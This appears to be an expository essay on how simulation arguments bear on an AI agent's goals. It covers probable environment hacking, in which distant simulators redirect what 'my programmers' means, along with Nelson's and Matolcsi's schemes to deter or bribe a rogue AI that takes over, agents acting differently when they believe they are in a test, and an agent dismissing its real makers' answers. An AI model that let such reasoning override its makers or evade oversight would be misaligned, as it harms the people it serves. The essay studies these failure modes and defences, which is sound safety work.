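An anchor fixes what an agent values, down to exactly what its makers mean by "diamond", but the agent can still be unsure which world it is in. An agent that wants diamonds in its makers' world will behave differently depending on whether it thinks it is already in their laboratory or in a test. How much this matters depends on where such beliefs could come from and how much they can change the behavior of an agent with a given anchor.

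### The simulation argument

One way to estimate the chance of being in a simulation is to count. Bostrom (2003), in *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?*, considers civilisations that become advanced enough to simulate their own ancestors, in enough detail for the simulated people to be conscious. He gives the fraction of all people with experiences like ours who live in simulations as

f_sim = (f_p × f_I × N_I) / (f_p × f_I × N_I + 1).

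Here f_p is the fraction of civilisations at our stage that become so advanced, f_I is the fraction of those that want to run such simulations, and N_I is the average number that an interested civilisation runs. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of civilisations get that far, 1% of those are interested, and each interested one runs a million simulations. The product is 100, so f_sim is 100/101, or about 99%.

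Bostrom expects N_I to be enormous. He estimates that simulating the entire mental history of humankind would take between 10^33 and 10^36 operations, and that a computer with the mass of a planet could perform 10^42 per second. If he is right, f_sim can be small only if f_p or f_I is close to zero. He concludes that either almost no civilisations reach the stage where they could run such simulations, or almost none that reach it run many, or almost everyone with experiences like ours is in one. Under his indifference principle, if you know that a fraction x of such people are in simulations, and nothing indicates which group you belong to, your credence that you are in one should be x. He suggests dividing our credence roughly evenly among the three possibilities, and so does not conclude that we are probably in a simulation.

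Bostrom and Kulczycki pointed out in 2011 that the formula works only if the civilisations that run simulations start out about as populous as those that don't. Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, illustrates this with one civilisation of ten people that later runs 1,000 simulations of ten people each, and another of a billion people that runs none. The formula gives 500/501 as the fraction of people who are in a simulation, but the actual fraction is only about one in 100,000.

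The estimates of computing power are a bigger problem. Bostrom's simulators save computing power by leaving out the inside of the Earth and representing distant stars only roughly. Carlsmith discusses the objection that our evidence for real stars is at least as good as our evidence about planet-sized computers. If we trust both, we have reason to think we aren't in one of these simplified simulations. If we are in one, the estimates have to hold in the simulators' world, which nobody here has observed.

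Carlsmith thinks the argument doesn't need the estimates. You might know, for example, that you belong to the group of people who seem to be living early in their civilisation's history. If nothing in your evidence favours being one of the group's unsimulated members, you can't be confident both that nearly all its members are simulated and that you aren't. Whatever credence you give to there being 999,999 simulated members for each unsimulated one, only a millionth of that credence can go to your being unsimulated.

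This rules out a combination of beliefs without determining which of them to change. Suppose someone starts with a 20% credence that most such people are in simulations, and no credence that they are in one themselves. They could accept a 20% chance of being in a simulation, or reduce the 20% to almost nothing. Carlsmith finds the second option dogmatic, like being so sure you aren't a copy that you expect a button for making a billion simulated copies of you to malfunction.

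The philosopher Teruji Thomas draws a much stronger conclusion from the same reasoning. Suppose you think that if you are unsimulated, there is a 1% chance that simulated people outnumber unsimulated people by a billion to one, and a 99% chance that there are no simulated people. The constraint then implies that you are at least ten million times more likely to be in a simulation than not. Carlsmith replies that you probably settled on the 1% without considering the constraint, and that you may lower it once you do.

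An agent's own case for being in a simulation could be much simpler. Its makers might tell it that they run 999 tests for every release, and that the tests look exactly like their laboratory. If it believes them and can't tell the difference, it should think there is only a 0.1% chance that it is the released copy. This estimate relies on a fact about an existing project instead of N_I, which is a forecast about civilisations that may never exist. But the worry about evidence still applies, because an agent in a test may have learned about its makers' habits from a document they wrote for the test.

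The makers might promise to mark every test clearly. Carlsmith considers a government that says it will put a tag reading "you are a sim" in the visual field of everyone it simulates. A citizen who sees no tag may feel reassured, but other simulators could create people who hear the same promise and see no tag either. He finds it unclear how strongly the missing tag should count as evidence that the citizen is not simulated.

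The astronomer Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, arrives at a lower probability for humans. He gives equal prior probability to two hypotheses, that nobody ever runs such simulations and that somebody does. If there are N simulated realities and one unsimulated one under the second hypothesis, the overall chance of being in a simulation is

1/2 × N / (N + 1),

which is always below 50%. This result depends heavily on the even odds he starts with. If the second hypothesis had a prior of 90%, the answer would approach 90% as N grew. Kipping adds that if humanity began to run such simulations itself, we would very probably be in one. An agent whose makers test it in simulations already has the corresponding evidence about tests.

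Kipping's model also suggests how deep in the stack an agent should expect to be. Suppose every reality that runs simulations runs λ of them, and a fraction p of the simulated realities run their own. When there are many levels and pλ is above 1, about 1 − 1/(pλ) of all realities are at the lowest level. If λ is 20 and p is one half, that is 90%. The agent could infer that it is probably at the bottom, but it wouldn't know how many levels are above it, because the number of levels is an input to the model.

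### Marks of the base level

An agent might do better by examining its world, as the AI researcher Nate Soares argued when criticising plans to keep an AI well behaved by leaving it unsure whether its training is over. He thinks the agent could distinguish the unsimulated world from its makers' tests because the unsimulated world is large enough to contain a good explanation of where the agent and its makers came from, and its laws may be so simple that adding a simulator would only complicate the account. A test world is too small to contain such an explanation, and it tends to have arbitrary features that somebody must have put there. Soares grants that people could in principle deceive a very capable agent about this, but he expects the deception to become harder as the agent learns more.

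Soares's marks are more useful for distinguishing a test that uses little computation from the world outside it than for distinguishing an unsimulated universe from a good simulation of one. If strangers with an immense computer run a large universe from simple laws, its inhabitants will find both marks. The agent can also judge its world's size only against worlds it has seen or can imagine. Even if Soares is right, the evidence would mainly lower the agent's credence that its makers are testing it. It would have much less bearing on whether the agent and its makers are all in somebody else's simulation.

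Soares answers that we should ask to what degree we are being simulated, instead of whether we are. This is close to the updateless view that an agent is all of its copies at once. A universe with certain laws can occur in its own right and also inside simulations in other universes, and its inhabitants are in all of these places. The degree to which they are simulated is then the simulations' share of the total weight.

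Suppose that each extra bit of description halves a universe's weight, as in AIXI's prior, and that our universe takes 500 bits to describe. Another universe also takes 500 bits, and locating a simulation of ours inside it takes 40 more. With these invented figures, the unsimulated occurrence has 2^40 times the weight of the simulated one, or about a trillion times. The degree would reach one half only if there were about a trillion such simulations, all equally easy to locate. Bostrom's indifference principle gives every observer the same weight, so with a trillion simulations it would make the inhabitants almost certain that they were in one.

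Soares thinks our universe is probably simulated only to a low degree, and that an agent here might therefore find this universe worth optimising for its own sake. He acknowledges that the metaphysics behind this may be confused. The weights also depend on the language the descriptions are written in, which was one of the complaints about Kosoy's utility functions over every computable universe.

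### Whether there is a base level to find

Soares's marks can identify a base level only if there is one. Bostrom points out that programmers can stack virtual machines to any depth, and that any beings who simulate us might themselves be simulated. He calls it "somewhat obscure" whether such a hierarchy has to end.

Philosophers have a similar dispute about matter. Schaffer, in *Is There a Fundamental Level?*, questions the common assumption that nature has a bottom level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the view that chains of dependence come to an end "metaphysical foundationalism", and the view that they don't "metaphysical infinitism". A third view, "metaphysical coherentism", allows the chains to form loops. A stack of simulations could have any of these structures, but it differs from a hierarchy of particles because even if physicists discovered the smallest particles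 in their world, a computer in another world might be simulating all of them.

It is easier to argue that the stack ends below us than that it ends above us. *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation* argues that computing power shrinks from each level to the next, until a simulation has too little to support a complex civilisation. For the levels above us, the same reasoning only requires that each computer be larger than the one below it. An endless series of such computers would be strange, but the argument does not rule it out.

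Wolpert rejects the limit below us too. He proves that a universe can simulate itself, so a simulated level need not be weaker than the level running it. The proof requires a computer whose memory can always be extended, so the limit could still hold in a universe with finite resources. A computer that simulates its own universe can finish calculating the state at a given moment only after that moment has passed.

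Wolpert then considers a diagram with an arrow from each universe to every universe it can simulate. Several arrows can lead to the same universe, so we could have more than one set of simulators. The arrows can also form a loop, in which we simulate beings who are simulating us. No universe in such a loop is the base level, and an agent that kept looking one level up would eventually return to where it started.

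Designers who tie a goal to the base level could have the utility function return zero if the stack is endless or forms a loop. The agent would then plan as though the stack had an end, even if it thought this very unlikely, much as the repaired AIXI-atomic planned as though the world were made of classical atoms. If the function instead returned nothing, the agent's expected utilities would be undefined and it couldn't rank its options. Goals tied to the embedded level or the makers' world avoid this problem because they don't require the stack to end, although "the makers" can be ambiguous for other reasons.

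Infinite collections of worlds also make it harder to say how likely an agent is to be in any of them. Wolpert notes that no uniform probability distribution exists over a countably infinite set of universes. Equal probabilities would add up to either zero or infinity, not 1. Carlsmith similarly says that simulation arguments work best in finite worlds, because it is unclear what fraction of infinitely many observers are in simulations. Designers can use unequal weights, as AIXI's prior does, but the agent's beliefs about its position then depend partly on the weights they chose.

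Wolpert doubts that a degree of belief about being in a simulation means much unless some decision depends on it. An agent deciding whether to make diamonds now or later faces such a decision.

### One choice under different anchors

Suppose the agent can build diamonds at once, or hold back and wait for its makers' approval. It considers three cases, and all the figures are invented:

- Case A, with a credence of 0.5: nothing is simulated, and the agent and its makers share one world.
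- Case B, with a credence of 0.3: the agent and its makers are together in one simulation, run by strangers.
- Case C, with a credence of 0.2: the makers are running the agent in a test, and their own world is unsimulated.

An agent that builds at once makes 100 local diamonds, meaning diamonds in the world where it has its camera and arm, while one that holds back makes only 10. In case C, however, holding back impresses the agent's makers, who release it into their world, where it makes R more diamonds.

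If the goal is tied to the level where the agent was switched on, building is worth 100 and holding back is worth 10 in every case. The agent therefore builds, whatever its credences and however large R is.

If the goal is tied to the makers' world, local diamonds count in cases A and B, where the makers live alongside the agent, but not in case C. The two options are worth

build: (0.5 + 0.3) × 100 = 80,

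hold back: (0.5 + 0.3) × 10 + 0.2 × R = 8 + 0.2R.

The agent holds back once R exceeds 360. The same calculation for some of the other goals, counting every diamond that qualifies as 1, gives:

| What the goal covers | Value of building | Value of holding back | Holds back if R exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level where the agent was switched on | 100 | 10 | No value of R is enough |
| Whichever level the agent ends up on | 100 | 8 + 0.2R | 460 |
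| Diamonds at any level | 100 | 10 + 0.2R | 450 |
| Makers' world | 80 | 8 + 0.2R | 360 |
| Base level | 50 | 5 + 0.2R | 225 |

The anchors also differ in which beliefs can change the agent's choice. Suppose the agent reads Bostrom and moves 0.4 of its credence from case A to case B. If its goal is about the makers' world, its choice stays the same, because local diamonds count in both cases. It therefore doesn't need to know how many levels there are above its makers, or whether the levels end. If its goal is about the base level, building is now worth 10 and holding back is worth 1 + 0.2R. The agent becomes more cautious without learning anything new about its makers, because it now holds back once R exceeds 45 instead of 225.

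What matters to the agent with a goal about the makers' world is its credence in case C. If this is c, the agent holds back when

R > 90 × (1 − c) / c.

If the agent's credence that it is in a test is 1%, it holds back only if R is above 8,910. But if release would let it make a million diamonds, it holds back as long as it thinks the chance that it is in a test is more than about 1 in 11,000. Evidence of the kind Soares describes would have to be very strong to bring its credence below that. So even an agent that is nearly certain it has left the test may keep behaving as if its makers were still deciding whether to release it.

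The agent that values only its starting level is the hardest to influence through its beliefs. This makes it suitable for tests like Hibbard's, but it also means that in case C it would turn down any number of diamonds in its makers' world for 90 extra ones inside the test.

### If the makers stop the test early

Suppose that in case C, the makers shut the test down as soon as the agent starts building, before it has finished a single diamond. For the agent that values its starting level, building is then worth 0.8 × 100, or 80, against 10 for holding back. It still builds, but its choice now depends on its beliefs. In general, building is worth 100 × (1 − c), so the agent holds back if c is above 0.9. If it believed that its makers ran 999 tests for every release, c would be about 0.999 and building would be worth only 0.1.

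The shutdown changes nothing for the agent that values its makers' world. Local diamonds in case C were already worthless to it, so it still holds back when R exceeds 360. For an agent that counts diamonds at any level, the value of building falls from 100 to 80, and the threshold for R falls from 450 to 350.

The results change if the shutdown doesn't depend on what the agent does. Suppose half of all tests end before either option has produced anything, perhaps because the project runs out of money. For the agent that values its starting level, building is then worth 90 and holding back 9, so its choice is as clear as before. For the agent that values its makers' world, holding back is worth only 8 + 0.1R, so R has to exceed 720 for holding back to be the better option.

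Simulators might also stop a simulation early because it needs too much computing power. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019) reports an argument that simulations within simulations would quickly need so much that termination becomes likely. Bostrom likewise suggests that if simulating even one advanced civilisation takes too much computing power, we should expect our simulators to stop when we are about to become one. This matters most to an agent that values diamonds at any level, because it may want to run simulations full of diamonds. Each one would use more computing power at every level above it and give simulators another reason to switch off the agent's world.

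### What the camera would show

If the goal is about percepts, the agent can't calculate what its options are worth without guessing what the people who control its inputs would show it. Suppose its utility is the number of diamonds its camera shows by the end of the project, and R is 100. If nobody interferes with the picture, building is worth 100. Holding back is worth

0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × (10 + 100) = 30,

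so the agent builds.

But the strangers in case B can send the camera any picture they like without adding a diamond to any world. If they would show 250 diamonds to an agent that held back, the middle term would rise from 3 to 75, holding back would be worth 102, and the agent would wait. If they would show 250 diamonds to an agent that built, building would be worth 145.

The agent knows almost nothing about these strangers. They may be interested in diamonds or in patience, or they may never look at this part of their simulation. If they wanted to influence the agent, they could also create diamonds in the world it shares with its makers, which would affect several of the other goals. The table covers only the case where they leave the simulation alone. In that case, the agent with a goal about its makers' world can treat case B exactly like case A. The agent with a percept goal can do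 so only if it is also confident they leave its camera alone.

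## Whether simulators can change what the goal points to

Simulators can change how well a percept agent scores by sending it pictures of diamonds, but this doesn't change the goal its designers wrote. If a goal instead refers to whoever is behind the agent's inputs, someone who runs enough copies of the agent may be able to change who the agent thinks that is.

### Probable environment hacking

Suppose the makers in World 2 tell an agent to do what its programmers want, and define its programmers as whoever causes the keystrokes it receives. Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, an article by Yudkowsky, describes how a superintelligence elsewhere could exploit such a goal. The attack, which he calls probable environment hacking, might go like this:

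1. The agent can't observe the cause of its keystrokes directly, so it relies on its best explanation of them.
2. A superintelligence with no connection to World 2 wants paperclips. It runs 999 copies of the agent, and gives each the kind of inputs that the original receives.
3. The original can't tell by introspection whether it is one of the copies. If it counts them all equally, it concludes that there is a 99.9% chance that it is.
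4. Its best explanation is now that the superintelligence produces the keystrokes, so its "programmers" are probably the superintelligence.
5. It starts making paperclips in World 2, where its actual makers live.

Nobody has altered the agent's code, and the agent is still trying to do what its programmers want. The superintelligence doesn't have to exist, because the harm comes from the agent's beliefs about it. Yudkowsky suggests that a superintelligence might use a logical decision theory, which treats its choice as linked to other agents' predictions of that choice. It would then have a reason to run the copies, and an agent that understood this would expect it to. The resources needed to simulate young AIs are very small compared with those it could gain by controlling everything that one of them might go on to acquire. The superintelligence would prefer not to run the copies at all,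 as long as the agent still expected them.

Yudkowsky expects the attack to succeed by default if the agent (1) reasons about what in the world causes its inputs, (2) thinks distant superintelligences probably use logical decision theories and care about what happens in its part of the universe, and (3) has a goal that simulators can redirect by inducing beliefs about its environment. An anchor can only affect the third condition. For most AIs, Yudkowsky would rather remove the second by keeping them from thinking about distant superintelligences at all. Christiano replied that this seemed futile, since any sophisticated AI could imagine whatever humans can imagine.

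Christiano was more hopeful that an agent would learn from failed predictions. If it were 99.999% sure that it was in a simulation, it would keep expecting interference that never came, and after a hundred failures it should learn to stop expecting it. Suppose an agent in a simulation would have a 50% chance of seeing interference each day. The agent's odds of being in a simulation start at about 100,000 to 1, and each uneventful day halves them, so after 17 days it thinks it is probably not in one. But if simulators reproduce ordinary life until the one decision they care about, the agent will have no failures to learn from.

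Christiano also considered an agent that makes only a few such errors. People could correct them one at a time, but he warned that they might occur in every prediction system at once and last until somebody intervened. The design would therefore have to ensure that a few errors can't do serious damage. Another commenter objected that the belief might not be an error. If the superintelligence really runs a million copies, a process that removes only false beliefs won't remove it.

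Christiano answered that giving every observer equal weight is a failure of learning. AIXI, for instance, weighs predictors by their length rather than counting observers, and some short predictors work as if the simulation argument were wrong. If the shortest of these is 20 bits longer than its best rival and predicts equally well, it has about a millionth of the rival's weight, however many copies somebody runs. This limits the agent's confidence that it is simulated, but a millionth protects the makers only if, under the goal, the unsimulated case matters more than a million times as much, and "Do what my programmers want" doesn't specify how much each case matters.

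### Nelson's threat to a rogue AI

The attack used to be called Christiano's hack until Christiano objected that others had probably seen the problem before him. Arbital now also credits a less general suggestion by Rolf Nelson, who in 2007 proposed that humans use simulations against a dangerous AI. People would publicly promise that if they built a friendly superintelligence, they would have it simulate a rogue AI that might have been built instead, with the same goals and inputs. They would switch off the simulated AI if it tried to destroy humanity, and otherwise let it finish whatever calculation it cared about. A real rogue AI that had read the promise couldn't be certain that it wasn't the simulated one.

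Nelson (2007), in *Adam Elga on deterrence*, notes that the philosopher Adam Elga described a similar plan in 2004, aimed at a human villain called Dr. Evil. Elga concluded that a rational Dr. Evil should let himself be deterred, but wasn't entirely comfortable with this conclusion.

Nelson also worked through a version for an agent like AIXI. Alice and Bob toss a coin to decide who builds an AI. Alice would build a friendly one, while Bob would build AIXI by mistake. Alice announces that if she wins, her AI will simulate Bob's and cut off its reward unless it leaves people reasonably free. If Bob's AI takes over without regard for people, it gets a reward of 1 if it is real and 0 if it is simulated. If it leaves them free, it gets 0.999 either way. Let q be its credence that it is in Alice's simulation. The options are worth

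take over regardless: 1 − q,

leave people free: 0.999,

so it leaves people free if q is above 0.001. Under AIXI's prior, the simulated explanation can be about 10 bits longer than the real one and still deter it.

In both plans the AI's goal stays the same, whether that is finishing a calculation or collecting reward. The simulations change what it believes will achieve the goal. They therefore combine a bribe with a threat, whereas probable environment hacking changes what the goal refers to.

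*Message to Any Future AI* extends Nelson's idea to tests with an unknown number of levels. An AI that passed one test and received its reward could suspect that the reward was part of another test. *A testable framework for AI alignment* proposes building such a belief directly into the AI. It draws an analogy with psychopathic people, in whom a belief in constant monitoring reduces antisocial behaviour.

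Nelson listed several ways his plan could fail. The AI's goal might refer to things defined as "outside any simulation", or it might include a rule against yielding to rewards and punishments. The AI might also make many simulated copies of itself. In *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012), he added that other simulation arguments might overwhelm his, and that the reward might be worth less than what the AI would give up by cooperating. Nelson counted these as problems because he hoped to influence a rogue AI, but AI makers who worry about hostile simulators could treat some of them as design suggestions.

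### An offer of ten planets

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) relies more on reward than on punishment. If humanity builds a safe superintelligence and spreads through the universe, Matolcsi wants humanity to run many convincing simulations of societies about to build advanced AI. When an unsafe AI takes over one of these simulations, the simulators watch what it does.

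To earn the reward, the AI must stop anyone from building other dangerous AIs and otherwise leave the humans alone. It must also change its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It has to do this before it is capable enough to find out whether it is in a simulation. If it complies, the simulators give it ten planets in their own world. If it harms the humans or starts testing whether its world is real, they stop it, and it can expect at best a server to run on.

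An AI that takes over an unsimulated Earth faces the same choice without knowing which case it is in. Suppose it values planets equally at any level, and let q be its credence that it is in one of these simulations. Sparing Earth costs it one planet if it is unsimulated and gains it ten if it is simulated. It should therefore spare Earth if

10q − (1 − q) > 0, or q > 1/11,

which is about 9%. This assumes that a simulated AI that refuses gets nothing it values, and that no other simulators are involved.

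If the AI would lose c by cooperating and the reward is r, the threshold is c/(c + r). The AI could lose much more than one planet, because keeping Earth habitable might delay its expansion into space. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose it at most a hundred-millionth of the reachable resources. If an AI cared about this loss, he would give it significantly more than it expected to lose. If the reward is always ten times the loss, the threshold remains 1/11.

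Whether q reaches 1/11 depends on who runs simulations. Suppose 1% of civilisations build a safe AI and each then runs 1,000 of Matolcsi's simulations, while unsafe AIs take over the other 99%. For every 100 civilisations, there are 1,000 simulated takeovers and 99 real ones, so q is about 91%. But a commenter pointed out that the unsafe AIs could run simulations too. If each also ran 1,000, in which an AI kept whatever it took, they would add 99,000 simulations. Then q would fall to about 1%, and an AI would no longer gain by sparing Earth.

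### Soares's objections

Matolcsi was responding to Soares, who had argued that clever simulation arguments wouldn't make a superintelligence spare humanity. Some of Soares's objections apply to weaker plans than Matolcsi's, such as that present-day humans can't fool a superintelligence and that nobody can get half a universe by offering less than half of one. Matolcsi agrees, but his simulators would be far more advanced than present-day humans and would offer ten planets in exchange for one. Soares also thinks a capable AI might refuse to give in to threats of torture. Matolcsi opposes such threats, and says his offer isn't a threat because even an AI that refuses it could retire comfortably on a server.

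A more serious objection is that simulators who offer a reward may be too rare to matter. Soares suspects that whether humanity succeeds is already almost settled. If success requires 75 lucky quantum events, each with even odds, humanity succeeds in only 2^(−75) of the branches of the universe starting from now. Even by trading all their matter, the survivors could hardly secure one star for humans in the other branches. Matolcsi doesn't believe the odds are that low. He adds that the simulators could come from any sufficiently similar civilisation, including one whose history diverged from ours 200 years ago, and that they could make up for poor odds by running more simulations.

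Soares also argued that unsafe AIs could want anything from paperclips to gold obelisks, so the survivors wouldn't know what to offer. Matolcsi replied that simulators can see what a simulated AI wants and reward it accordingly. The real AI doesn't have to resemble the simulated one, as long as neither can tell which it is.

In the comments, Soares argues that the simulators would have to guess which AIs the laws of physics actually produce. If their guesses have N bits of uncertainty, any particular AI gets only about 2^(−N) of their attention, so it should be almost certain that it is unsimulated. He compares the task to drawing a box of gas that was once squeezed into a corner. It's easy to draw a plausible arrangement of the particles, but very hard to draw one that would return to the corner if time ran backwards.

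Matolcsi answered that the AI also doesn't know which details physics would produce, so its own details are just as surprising if it is real as if it is simulated, and the factor of 2^(−N) cancels out. If half of all civilisations succeed and each successful one simulates two AI takeovers, he thinks an AI that has just taken over should assign a probability of 2/3 to being simulated.

Soares's argument would be stronger if the AI could calculate which worlds arise from the Big Bang. It can't, but Soares thinks it should still assume its world has the simple origin it appears to have. He admits that nobody has a satisfactory theory of how minds much smaller than the universe should treat explanations they can't check. Matolcsi offered to bet $100 on what judges they both accepted would decide, and Soares was willing to take the bet.

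Soares also thinks people in a good future might prefer to use the planets themselves rather than keep the promise, but Matolcsi needs only a few people to keep it. One commenter compared the promise to a child's vow to spend all his adult money on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi thought an adult might well keep such a vow if it cost only a hundred-millionth of his money.

### The offer under each anchor

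The threshold of 1/11 applies to an agent that values planets at any level of reality. If its goal refers to only one level, the ten planets may be worth nothing to it. In Matolcsi's simulations, the people who appear to have built the AI are usually inside the simulation too.

| What the goal covers | What ten planets outside are worth | What else the simulators could offer |
|---|---|---|
| Planets at any level | Ten planets | More planets, inside or outside |
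| Embedded level | Nothing | Planets inside the simulation |
| Makers' world, if the makers are inside | Nothing | Planets inside the simulation |
| Makers' world, if the makers are outside | Ten planets | More planets outside |
| Base level | Ten planets if the simulators are unsimulated, otherwise nothing | Only something that affects the base level |
| Percepts | Nothing, unless the camera shows them | Pictures of planets |

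An agent with an embedded-level goal would turn down the ten planets, but the simulators control its level completely. They could offer to add a million planets to the simulation, and the agent would accept if its credence that they would do so were above 1 in 1,000,001. Simulating planets would probably take them far fewer resources than providing real ones. Threatening to stop the agent would also work. Tying the goal to the embedded level therefore protects the agent against the first bribe but makes other bribes easier to offer.

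Simulators can influence a percept agent even more easily, by showing it pictures. An agent that values its makers' world is harder to bribe if the makers are somewhere the simulators can't reach. If the makers are inside the simulation, the simulators can bribe the agent by creating diamonds or planets there too.

The makers' anchor also works only if the agent identifies its makers correctly. The simulated people wrote the agent's code, but the simulators set up the history in which they wrote it. If the agent traces the causes of its code back to the simulators, the simulators' ten planets count toward its goal. The simulation then changes what the goal refers to as well as what will achieve it.

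What an embedded-level goal refers to can also change. "The world that contains my camera and arm" still identifies a world by what causes the agent's inputs, so an agent that thinks it is probably a simulated copy will think the phrase probably refers to a simulation. Fixing the level at switch-on doesn't prevent this, because a copy's first percept was also caused by a simulation. The agent will keep making diamonds if that works equally well in every world it might be in. But if it expects the simulators to reward paperclips with simulated diamonds, it may make paperclips even if it is in the original world.

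### Cancelling the simulators' influence

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a reward rule to make deals with distant parties worthless. A random event X determines whether the agent is switched on, and the agent gets credit only for the difference that this makes:

credit = E(U | X) − E(U | not X).

A party with no causal connection to the agent can't observe X, so it has to offer the same deal in both cases. If it would provide ten planets either way, the agent's credit is 10 − 10, or zero.

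Armstrong recognised that this doesn't work if the agent is in a simulation. X then happens inside the simulation, where the simulators can see it. They can choose to provide ten planets only if the agent is switched on, which makes its credit 10 − 0. The rule also leaves U unchanged, so if U refers to "my programmers", the rule doesn't determine who they are.

Armstrong next suggested defining U in terms of good outcomes in a universe that roughly follows known physics, will last for trillions of years and limits how fast information can travel. An agent with this goal would ignore miracles, however convincing. Even if every electron spoke to it with the voice of God, it would treat that as a quantum fluke. He thought this goal might make the agent too incompetent in strange worlds, so he also considered multiplying U by a realism factor r, close to 1 for plausible worlds and much lower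 for miraculous or clearly simulated ones.

Applied to Matolcsi's offer, with r equal to 1 for the agent's own world if it is real, the agent spares Earth if

10rq > 1 − q.

If r is 0.001 in the simulated case, q has to be above about 99%. The simulators can offset this by offering 10,000 planets, which brings the threshold back to 1/11. Designers can prevent this by capping the utility of any outcome, but a moderate bribe could still work if the agent became confident enough that it was simulated.

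A detailed enough simulation would also be treated as a realistic world. Armstrong accepts this because he thinks the people in it would matter morally as much as anyone else, but it means hostile simulators can avoid the discount if they use enough computing power. The discount may also apply to the agent's makers if they live in a simulation. The agent in World 3 might find clear evidence that World 2 is simulated, and would then give little weight to the diamonds its makers wanted. Armstrong grants that any rule that makes an agent act as though it were unsimulated has a real downside if the agent is simulated.

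### Asking the programmers

An agent that is unsure who its programmers are could ask the people at the keyboard before doing anything drastic. But each simulated copy of the agent can ask too, and whoever answers can say "we are your programmers, and we want paperclips". In the original world, the real programmers would say they don't want paperclips. If the agent treats their message only as evidence about what its programmers want, it may decide that a superintelligence wrote the message as part of a simulation, and disregard it.

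On Arbital, Yudkowsky is wary of designs in which the agent's beliefs about its environment could be enough to cause a catastrophe. He would prefer a more direct check that depends on an input the makers can trigger themselves, such as a switch. A distant superintelligence can change what the agent believes about the cause of the switch's signal, but it can't stop the makers from pressing the switch in their own laboratory. If the agent may not act without the signal, the check doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs about who sent it.

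Requiring a signal from the makers before the agent can act protects against simulators elsewhere, but not against the people in World 1 who run the makers' world, because they can send or block the signal themselves. The difficulties with percept goals also remain, since an agent that needs a signal has a reason to press the switch itself. The makers also have to understand what they are approving. If the agent asks whether it should "make diamonds for its programmers", they may say yes without realising whom it means by "its programmers".

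### Choosing a different prior

If hostile simulators succeed by exploiting the agent's prior, its designers might hope to stop them by choosing a different one. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* and the Christiano argument that inspired it concern predictors that, like AIXI, favour short programs. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, by a former sceptic, points to a particular weakness of such predictors, which is that they don't expect to be running on a computer inside the world they are predicting. The sceptic now gives the argument some credence for this reason, but still has many reservations.

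In a later post, *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, Matolcsi argues that the problem doesn't depend on favouring short programs. He imagines a civilisation that has built an oracle, an AI that only makes honest predictions. The civilisation is deciding whether to fight its alien neighbours or give in to their territorial demands, so it asks the oracle how likely its President is to approve of each choice ten years later.

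The oracle reasons that it is probably in a simulation, because simulators have a strong interest in such important moments. It also suspects that the simulation is meant to influence oracles like it. The simulators can make surrender turn out wonderfully, so the oracle predicts that the President will approve of surrender. If the civilisation is not simulated, it gives up its territory and gets nothing in return. The oracle reaches this conclusion just by counting simulations. Under a prior that favours short descriptions, a single simulation in an easily described place could have the same effect as many.

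Matolcsi thinks the civilisation's main mistake was to ask for a probability when it needed an expected value. Suppose the civilisation has a 99.9% chance of being in a small simulation where its decision affects one planet, and a 0.1% chance of being unsimulated, where its decision affects a billion. The simulated case contributes about 1 planet to the expected stakes, and the unsimulated case contributes a million. The civilisation should therefore base its decision mainly on what would happen if it were unsimulated, even though it probably isn't.

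This works against simulators who can offer only small rewards inside simulations that take little compute to run. If they credibly offer large rewards in their own world, those rewards count towards the expected value too, and Matolcsi would accept some such deals as fair. The calculation also requires the agent to have a goal by which it can compare planets at different levels. An oracle that cares only about accurate predictions has no such goal. Its designers could score it only on its predictions about their own world, so that its accuracy inside other simulations wouldn't count. It would then need a rule for recognising its designers, and simulators could try to mislead it about who they are.
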